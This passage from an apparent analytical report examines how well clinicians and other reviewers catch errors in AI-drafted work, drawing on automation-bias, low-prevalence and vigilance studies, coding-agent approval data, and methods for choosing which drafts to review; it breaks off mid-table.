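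Legal errors spread across the same range. For one British immigration case, Charlotin's database lists one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones. A search exposes the fabricated case, but the lawyer must read the other four to see that they don't support the argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer responded to a complaint about fabricated quotations by filing a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot be enough "even in principle" to catch a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions, because the only way to find it is to redo the research.

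### Does checking mean redoing the work?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, extend that argument to most analytical work, using examples from policing. When an older, single-task tool such as a facial-recognition system proposes a match, an officer can decide whether it makes sense given what else she knows, without repeating the system's calculation. A language model that summarises a case file takes over the officer's analysis. To identify an error in the summary, she must already know the correct analysis or work it out. If she already knows it, the summary is redundant, and if she works it out, she has done the work the model was supposed to save her. They conclude that it is incoherent to promise both the time savings of automation and the safety of human judgement for the same work.

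Many answers are easier to check than to produce. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 may have to try two dozen divisions, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is right. A reviewer can also often reject an answer without having a better one. For example, a lawyer can show that a case does not exist without knowing which case the brief should have cited.

This reply holds for errors evident on reading. It also holds for errors that one source would reveal, provided the reviewer knows where to look and the draft doesn't contain too many separate claims. It mostly fails for missing content, because the reviewer would have to check the whole record to know that nothing important is missing. It can still work when a short list defines what must be included. For example, a clinician can check that a paper covers allergies, drugs and pending tests much faster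 than she can consider what else might matter.

Relins and Birks are largely right about conclusions that rest on weighing a lot of evidence. The partial exception is that refuting a conclusion can be easier than confirming it. If a draft attributes a patient's kidney injury to a new drug, but the blood tests were already abnormal before the first dose, a clinician can reject the explanation by comparing two dates. Finding no such contradiction would not confirm it, though. Relins and Birks's argument does not cover errors beyond the reviewer's ability, since she could not get the right answer even by starting again.

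A draft can still help someone who already knows the answer, which weakens the other half of the dilemma. A doctor who has treated a patient for a week knows most of what belongs in the discharge paper. The model saves her the work of writing it, and she knows enough to check the draft quickly. A doctor who has never met the patient is much closer to the police officer with an unfamiliar case file.

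Whether review saves time overall is a matter of arithmetic. If writing a paper takes time w, checking a draft takes k, and the reviewer must rewrite a share r of the drafts from scratch, review saves time when

**k + rw < w**

With the times assumed in the table, and not counting rewrites, a clinician who only reads the draft saves 19 of the 20 minutes. If she also compares the drugs with the chart, she saves 16, and if she also searches the record for missing content, she saves 8. If she also redoes the analysis, the checks take 12 minutes longer than writing the paper herself. Relins and Birks are therefore right that deeper checking uses up the time saved, but a hospital can choose how deeply to check.

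Measured times vary widely. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in South Korea wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without an AI draft. The median time for these short notes was 32.0 seconds with a draft and 69.5 seconds without. The assisted notes also scored higher for correctness (4.38 out of 5, compared with 4.20), according to the trade journal JUCM. But 32 seconds leaves little time to search a record for missing content, and the edited notes scored slightly lower for completeness than the untouched drafts (4.23 compared with 4.34).

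*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot trial with 17 physicians at Kyoto University Hospital. Discharge summaries took 59 seconds less with an LLM draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few physicians, and referral letters took longer. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note. These times don't measure how many errors the clinicians caught, so a fast review may have been efficient or shallow.

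When a full check is impractical, Williams lists options for a lawyer, including not using the tool, checking only part of the output and accepting the remaining risk, or giving the tool only the parts of the task she can verify. The hospital could likewise have the model fill in the drugs and test results, which a clinician can compare with the chart, and have the doctor who treated the patient write the explanation of what went wrong.

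### What an average catch rate hides

Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 300 errors are evident on reading or contradict something the clinician remembers, and that she catches 80% of them. The other 200 are missing content or plausible details that she would have to compare with the record, and she catches 25%. These rates are close to the two in the paediatric trial. Her overall catch rate is

**(100 × 0.80 + 200 × 0.25) / 300 = 130 / 300 = 43%**

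This is the catch rate assumed for the hospital from the start, but neither group has that rate. Of the 170 errors that get through, 150 are in the second group. Clinicians who read attentively enough to catch every error in the first group would find only 20 more. Doubling the catch rate in the second group to 50% would find 50 more, but would require a different kind of check, such as going through the chart with a list.

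The overall catch rate can also change even if the clinicians work no differently. If a new model makes half as many of the easily spotted errors and just as many of the others, the clinicians will catch 40 of 50 and 50 of 200, or 36% overall. That is 7 percentage points lower than before, even though ten fewer wrong papers leave the hospital. Overestimating the clinicians is more dangerous than underestimating them. A hospital that tested its clinicians only on errors like the first hundred would measure a catch rate of 80% and expect 60 of the original 300 wrong papers to go out, when the true number was 170.

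## Estimating how often reviewers accept wrong answers

The 80% and 25% catch rates in the hospital example are assumptions, and the true rates can't be found from the hospital's records. Researchers can measure a catch rate by planting known mistakes in a reviewer's work and counting how many she corrects. Experiments of this kind with doctors suggest catch rates from about 20% to 60%. The doctors, tasks and errors differed between experiments, so a hospital that wants to use one of these figures needs to know how that experiment was done.

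### Experiments with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category from a fake AI system, which the radiologists believed was real and new. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

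| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a catch rate, because a radiologist who gave the right category despite a wrong suggestion had corrected the error. The rate more than doubled with experience, but even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the errors.

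The middle column also contains a wrong override rate. When the pretend AI suggested the correct category, the radiologists still chose a different one 18% to 20% of the time. If these rates held across the 40 test images, the inexperienced radiologists gave about 15 wrong ratings each, compared with the pretend AI's 12. Some of this may be ordinary disagreement about where one category ends and the next begins.

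The catch rate doesn't show how often the radiologists accepted a wrong suggestion, since some may have rejected it and chosen another wrong category. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, therefore counts automation bias only when the trainee's answer matches the AI's wrong one. This measures deference better, but a hospital deciding whether review is safe enough needs the catch rate, because the patient gets a wrong result in both cases.

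Biro and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much closer to checking discharge papers. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for doctors, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. On average the physicians missed two thirds of these, and only one of the 20 addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

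The study used only four errors, so its result depends heavily on which four the researchers chose. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so the four were about equally hard. Recruiting another hundred physicians would have made the estimate for these four errors more precise, but it would not have shown how physicians handle a different kind of error.

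Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

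Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the simpler measure of whether the participant's first-choice diagnosis was right, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%.

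These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice, so they understate what happened on the other three. Suppose the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice. For the flawed-advice group to average 76.1% overall, its first-choice accuracy on the flawed cases, x, must satisfy

**(90.5 + x) / 2 = 76.1**

which gives x = 61.7%. That corresponds to a catch rate of about 62%, nearly twice the figure for the patient messages.

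Even this estimate is probably too generous for a hospital where every clinician sees a draft. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The others never read a wrong recommendation and so can't have been misled by one. The 70% must therefore account for the whole 29-point drop, which means their own scores fell by about 41 points on average. If they would otherwise have scored 90.5% like everyone else, their catch rate was close to 50%.

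The course evidently did not make the physicians immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

### Is it the machine or the wrong advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this trial does not isolate automation bias, because wrong information misleads people regardless of who supplies it. A physician who reads a confident but mistaken opinion from a colleague may make the same kind of mistake. The trial can't rule this out, because both groups received advice from the same source and only its correctness differed.

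The trial also had no group that worked without the advice. The gap between its two groups therefore combines two effects:

**(accuracy with right advice − accuracy with no advice) + (accuracy with no advice − accuracy with wrong advice)**

The first bracket is how much right advice helps, and the second is how much wrong advice harms. If few physicians could solve a case alone, most of the gap could come from the help of right advice, in which case wrong advice did little harm. The mammography experiment has the same limitation, because it compared right suggestions with wrong ones.

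Other experiments do include an unaided condition, and they show that wrong advice can make reviewers less accurate. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels, once with AI findings and once without. On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature that looked like an aneurysm, which is a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

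Without the unaided readings, the very experienced readers would have appeared to fall for the AI's false alarms in 11 of 30 readings, or 37%. But they gave just as many suspicious ratings without the AI, so it's more likely that these scans are hard to read. The groups are small, so the finding that experience gave complete protection may well not hold up. Experience didn't give complete protection in the mammography experiment either, though without an unaided condition we can't tell how much of the very experienced radiologists' 54% error rate came from the wrong suggestions.

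AI can also do harm by failing to mark something. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. It is harder to attribute this drop to false information, because nobody told the readers that the unmarked areas were healthy. They seem to have looked less carefully because there was no mark, much like the students in the flight simulator who missed events that their computer aid did not announce.

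Misleading AI explanations also seem to harm medical students more than correct ones help them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 students to see correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not improve it significantly. Correct explanations may still help, but the results suggest that most of the difference in accuracy between students shown correct and misleading explanations comes from the harm done by the misleading ones.

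These designs establish that people do worse with wrong or missing advice than with no advice. To test whether it matters that the advice came from a machine, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only the label. The same review reports one such experiment, in which physicians received identical wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, as Zwaan and colleagues would predict.

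The largest test of the label took place outside medicine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some groups of teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others that an AI system had. The grade was always wrong, either too harsh for work with four right answers, which deserved 8, or too lenient for work with one right answer, which deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

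When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. When it was too harsh, the teachers' final grades were an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.59 points if they thought an AI system had. The difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression, which puts the difference at 0.30 points.

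Either way, the label accounts for a small part of the remaining error. A teacher who left the harsh grade at 5 would have been 3 points off, and the teachers were off by nearly half that much even when they thought the grade came from a colleague. We can't attribute all of that error to the proposed grade, because no group graded the work without one, and some teachers may have thought that four right answers out of five deserved a 7. Still, many experienced teachers did not fully correct errors that were evident on reading.

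The teachers' reasons are less clear than their behaviour. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the label's effect on harsh grades to how able and responsible the teachers thought the AI grader was. Yet on average the teachers rated the AI grader well below the human colleague, whether the grade was harsh or lenient, which makes it hard to explain their behaviour as deference to a more capable marker. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. A hospital's keenest users of AI may therefore not be its best reviewers.

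The direction of the error also mattered among the radiologists. When the pretend AI suggested a category that was too suspicious, inexperienced radiologists moved towards it much more than very experienced ones, with an average bias score of 4.0 compared with 1.2. The teachers deferred to an AI that seemed strict, and the inexperienced radiologists deferred to one that seemed cautious. If clinicians behave similarly, they may be less likely to remove an unnecessary blood test from a draft than to restore a necessary one that was left out, though nobody has tested this on discharge papers.

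Zwaan and colleagues' objection therefore seems largely right about these experiments, in which wrong advice did most of the harm whatever its source. But experiments that change only the label may miss part of what makes a machine different. A clinician who signs AI drafts every day sees hundreds that are mostly correct and may get into the habit of relying on them. Each teacher saw only one grade and so had no time to form that habit.

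The hospital can estimate how many wrong papers go out without knowing whether reviewers miss errors because a machine wrote the draft or because any plausible draft would sway them. But the choice of remedy depends on the cause. If any plausible draft sways reviewers, warning clinicians that AI makes mistakes will not help much. In that case, reviewers may also miss errors in junior doctors' drafts, so a low catch rate is not in itself a reason to go back to them. The hospital would have to compare how many errors each kind of draft contains and how many survive review.

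### Whether reviewers learn from the results

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether reviewers become more sceptical once they see a system's advice turn out wrong. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

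The classification was useless because both groups of patients responded identically. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Correct rating | High-sensitivity patients given the drug | Low-sensitivity patients given the drug | Rating for high sensitivity | Rating for low sensitivity |
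|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 50 | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Second experiment | 0 | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the classification when choosing whom to treat, and after 60 patients they still believed the drug worked better for the patients the AI had called highly sensitive.

The physicians had the evidence to discover that the classification was wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 high-sensitivity patients, of whom about 19 would have recovered, and to about 17 low-sensitivity patients, of whom about 12 would have recovered, a rate of about 70% in both groups. But because the physicians followed the classification, the average physician left only about three high-sensitivity patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. People who act on a wrong classification can therefore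 collect less of the evidence that would show it is wrong.

Only part of the physicians' error came from the classification. In the second experiment, they rated a useless drug 47 even for patients the AI had marked as unlikely to benefit. People often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway, and the classification added about 20 points to that error. The effect also doesn't require an AI label. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when they gave the task to members of the public without describing the classification as AI-based.

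The physicians also had only the label and the recoveries to go on, whereas real doctors would know much more about each patient. As Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, deferring to a classification system may be sensible at first when the disease is unfamiliar, but it is harder to defend after 60 patients. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow it measurably more, so a staff survey about trust in a system may be a poor guide to how carefully people check it.

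The experiments don't provide a catch rate, since the physicians had no draft to correct. They do suggest that the hospital should not expect its catch rate to rise as clinicians gain experience with the model, because its clinicians get much weaker feedback than those physicians did. A clinician who signs a discharge paper with a wrong dose may never hear what happened to the patient, and if the patient comes back, another doctor may treat them.

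### Carrying a figure over to another setting

The first step is to check that the figure is a catch rate. In the trial in Pakistan, the estimated score on cases with flawed advice was between 50% and 62%. The trial is often summarised by its overall scores of 84.9% and 73.3%, which could lead a manager to think that reviewers given flawed advice are still right nearly three quarters of the time. Scoring rules also affect the catch rate. The simulation with trainee radiologists grouped BI-RADS categories by what they would mean for the patient, so a trainee who chose category 1 instead of 2 still counted as right. Requiring the exact category would give a lower catch rate for the same answers.

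The next step is to compare the experiment with daily work. The table shows which way each difference probably pushes the measured catch rate.

| Feature of the experiment | Compared with daily work, its catch rate is probably | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 22% to 50% of cases | Too high | Reviewers who keep finding errors stay alert |
| More than 12 minutes per case, as in Pakistan | Too high | A clinician signing drafts between other duties has less time |
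| Reviewers know that researchers are observing them | Too high | People tend to be more careful when someone is watching |
| All the evidence is on one page or screen | Too high | In a hospital, the clinician may have to search a long record |
| No real patient can come to harm | Too low | Reviewers have less reason to make an effort |
| Reviewers have never met the patient | Too low for the treating doctor | She would notice some errors from memory |
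| Reviewers are students or trainees | Too low for senior staff | Experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors |

We can't assume these differences cancel out, because nobody knows how large most of them are. Experience is the exception, since the mammography experiment measured its effect directly. The difference in error frequency is a particular worry for the hospital, because its clinicians encounter a consequential error in about one draft in 33, while the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment encountered one in every four or five.

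Whether a feature of an experiment distorts its estimate depends on who will do the reviewing in practice. If junior doctors sign most of the hospital's discharge papers, an experiment with inexperienced reviewers is more relevant than one with consultants.

Results from real practice could settle some of this, but they are scarce and easy to overinterpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in clinics, compared notes written by doctors with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text.

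The similarity between the notes is some reassurance that the chatbot did not change doctors' decisions wholesale, but it can't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would catch. If the chatbot was usually right, doctors who adopted its conclusions would write similar notes to doctors who reached the same conclusions independently. The analysis also pooled all the notes instead of looking at those where the chatbot had made a mistake.

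The hospital should also adjust for the kinds of error its own model makes. Suppose that in an experiment like the one with patient messages, half of the planted errors were wrong content, of which the physicians caught 50%, and half were missing content, of which they caught 16%. The average is 33%. If missing content makes up three quarters of the hospital's errors, the figure to carry over is

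**0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 16% = 24.5%**

With 300 errors, that means about 226 wrong papers go out, compared with 201 at the unadjusted rate. This correction can't be made from an average alone, which is a good reason to prefer an experiment that lists its errors and how many people caught each.

Wrong override rates need even more caution. If the radiologists' rate of 18% applied to the hospital's 9,700 correct drafts, clinicians would wrongly change about 1,750 of them, which is very hard to believe. Radiologists have to choose between neighbouring categories on every image, so they have many chances to disagree with a correct suggestion, whereas a clinician reading a correct dose has little reason to change it.

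These adjustments will give the hospital a range of catch rates. Without its own measurements, it might reasonably plan for a rate between 20%, the figure for inexperienced radiologists, and 50%, the estimate for the physicians in Pakistan who consulted ChatGPT. Between 150 and 240 wrong papers would then go out for every 10,000 drafts. The true figure could fall outside this range, especially if the rarity of errors greatly lowers the catch rate.

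A range that wide is sometimes enough to make a decision. If the hospital would consider 150 wrong papers unacceptable, it can't rely on this kind of review. If it could tolerate 240, it can probably proceed and monitor the results. If its limit lies between the two, say at 200, borrowed figures aren't precise enough, and the hospital will have to plant errors in its own drafts.

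## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

Clinicians tend to catch a smaller share of errors when they have more papers to read. In 167 hours, the hospital's clinicians can read 10,000 papers for a minute each or 1,000 papers for ten minutes each. Most of the 10,000 contain no errors, and people who rarely find errors miss more of them. If the hospital can pick the right 1,000, it may catch as many errors without reading the rest.

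### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for a tool among other objects on a screen, a simplified version of checking luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar gap among breast radiologists. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work, slowly enough that only about 1% of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. They knew the second round was an experiment, so rarity wasn't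 the only difference. But people usually try harder when they believe a patient depends on them, which should have made the gap smaller.

The hospital's errors are more common, appearing in 3% of drafts, but each kind of error is much rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A clinician who is alert to wrong doses may therefore still overlook the omission of a penicillin allergy if it happens in only a few of every 10,000 drafts.

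*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examines what happens when errors become common. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Half of the mammograms came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
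|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, half with cancer | 81% | 67% |
| The same radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

The study radiologists found more cancers than the original radiologists but raised many more false alarms. The study radiologists were different people and didn't have the women's earlier images, so rarity can't account for the whole difference. The third row is a cleaner comparison. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and it moved the radiologists' results back towards those of ordinary screening. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had previously found.

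When something is rare, people seem to demand more evidence before they report it, but they don't seem to become worse at seeing it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift was larger in small studies than in big ones, so the pooled figure may be too high. It was also larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Clinicians seldom get this feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect in a hospital.

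Inattention may also explain some of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people. The two explanations are hard to separate because someone whose mind has wandered also reports nothing.

Wolfe and his colleagues later tried seven simple remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. Selecting drafts that are more likely to be wrong has a similar effect, because it makes errors more common among those the clinician reads. It may also make her suspicious of correct drafts, but she can check the chart before changing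 anything, so most of her false alarms should waste time without doing harm.

### Long sessions and divided attention

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth began studying it in 1943, after British airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report each double jump. Detection fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention did not (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

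A clinician with a stack of papers has a big advantage over Mackworth's observers because a paper is still there if she looks away. The best evidence on this kind of work comes from *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), which analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 specialists who chose their own pace and breaks. The share of cancers they found did not fall over 200 consecutive cases. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th case, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms, and they also got faster. A Norwegian study found that cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, but differences in which cases came first were more likely to have affected its result.

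The hospital therefore has little reason to impose short sessions on clinicians who can pause when they like, and more reason to worry about what else they are doing while they review. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people each completed four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while also watching for malfunctions that an automated system had missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the system's failures than those with alternating reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference.

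A language model that drafts well every day is more like the constant automation, and a clinician who signs papers between ward duties is more like the people with three tasks. Setting aside time for review might therefore help more than shortening the review, though that inference rests on results from a flight simulator.

### Approving a coding agent's requests

The largest recent body of data on routine approval comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. Many of them ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier figure, quoted by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, was 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the point at which people stop paying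 close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of fatigue. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Testing reviewers on dangerous commands is much more informative. According to the software site Hyrax, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, at a steady rate. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it used its comparison to justify making automatic approval the default, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

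Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which set out a whole piece of work before it starts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests with little attention. Plans may also need changing more often, since two good developers can disagree about how to do a job. Relying on plans is also risky. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. Still, the figures suggest that people can review a few substantial decisions more carefully than a long series of small ones.

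Experience does not seem to make users check more. The Decoder reports that, in a study by Anthropic, new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users granted it more autonomy as they gained experience. Some of this added trust may be well founded, since the models were improving over the same period.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who only reviews discharge papers gets less practice at deciding what belongs in them. She may also know less about the patient. AHRQ points to the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves. A clinician who reads a draft instead of writing one may therefore remember less to compare the next draft with.

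The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They compared only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

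Venet Osmani, who works on clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, replied that the total number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled over the same period, so a heavier workload could explain the drop. The study can't rule this out because it compared two periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, in which case the change could be easier to reverse.

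The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, proposes regular practice without the system, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot, but it gives no data on how much practice is enough. If the hospital's clinicians wrote one paper in twenty from scratch, that would take 167 hours per 10,000 papers, the same time as spending a minute reading each draft. The hospital could reduce the cost by giving most of this work to junior doctors, who have the most to learn from it.

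### Selecting by confidence, stakes or disagreement

The simplest way to choose drafts for review is to have the model rate its confidence in each one and send the lowest-rated drafts to a clinician. The ratings needn't be accurate, as long as wrong drafts rank below right ones. If a model rated its wrong drafts at 95% and its right ones at 99%, it would be badly overconfident about the wrong ones, but the ranking would be perfect. The method fails when the model gives wrong answers some of its highest ratings, as happened with the economics problems that contained a red herring. Whether to show clinicians the ratings is a separate question.

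Selecting outputs by how much harm an error could cause avoids relying on the model's own confidence estimates. The hospital could check every paper for a patient on insulin or a blood thinner. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes an American state that took a similar approach to food-assistance payments. Experienced caseworkers checked only income, which took them under five minutes a case, and the state projected that selecting cases by three simple rules would cut its payment error rate by about a quarter. Selecting by potential harm misses dangerous errors in cases that look routine, such as an allergy left out of the paper for a patient who had a hernia repair. The hospital should also take the list of drugs from the chart rather than the draft, because a draft that wrongly leaves out a blood thinner would not be selected for review.

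A third way is to run the model several times and select the papers on which its answers disagree in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues grouped answers that implied each other and calculated how widely they were spread over the groups:

**H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ**

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten runs all give a dose of 5 mg, H is zero. If nine give 5 mg and one gives 50 mg, H is 0.33, and if they split evenly, H is 0.69. The hospital would then send the papers with the highest values to a clinician. Like other measures of disagreement between runs, it misses consistent errors, which made up nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures in *Humanity's First Exam*.

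### Errors that models share

Comparing drafts from two different models can expose some consistent errors. It is less effective for correlated errors, which both models tend to make on the same cases, and it misses an error entirely when both give the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. A hospital that replaces both its models with better ones may therefore have fewer errors overall but miss a larger share of the remaining errors when it compares the models'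 answers.

The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not mean that a second model would repeat 60% of the first one's errors. Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the hospital's 100 consistently wrong papers. It would then repeat the first model's wrong answer on about 30 papers, or 60% of those 50, and the two models would disagree on the other 70. However, the 60% comes from multiple-choice questions, and there are many more ways to get a discharge paper wrong.

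A second model can also look for specific faults instead of writing an alternative draft. Chohlas-Wood simulated this for food-assistance payments, where a statistical risk score shows staff which cases are likely to contain an error but not where the error is. Using the risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with AI flags.

The simulation's assumptions explain much of this advantage. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags would be right, that staff would need five minutes to examine each, and that they would correct 80% of the real errors. That comes to about eight minutes per correction. Without a flag, staff take ten minutes to check each part of a case and have a 50% chance of correcting any errors in it. If one part in five contained an error, they would spend 100 minutes per correction. The advantage persisted across a wide range of other assumptions, but nobody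 yet knows whether AI can flag payment errors this well.

The flags also can't reveal income that an applicant never disclosed, since the file contains no trace of it. Likewise, if nobody recorded a patient's allergy in the notes, the hospital's models will agree on a draft that leaves it out.

### One thousand papers or ten thousand

Suppose 200 of the hospital's 300 errors are unstable and 100 are consistent. The hospital runs the model several times on each case and flags the 1,000 papers with the most disagreement. These contain 160 of the unstable errors and 5 of the consistent ones. Clinicians give each flagged paper a full check, which includes comparing the drugs with the chart and searching the record for missing content. They catch 80% of the errors in these papers.

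| | Read all 10,000 papers | Check only the 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
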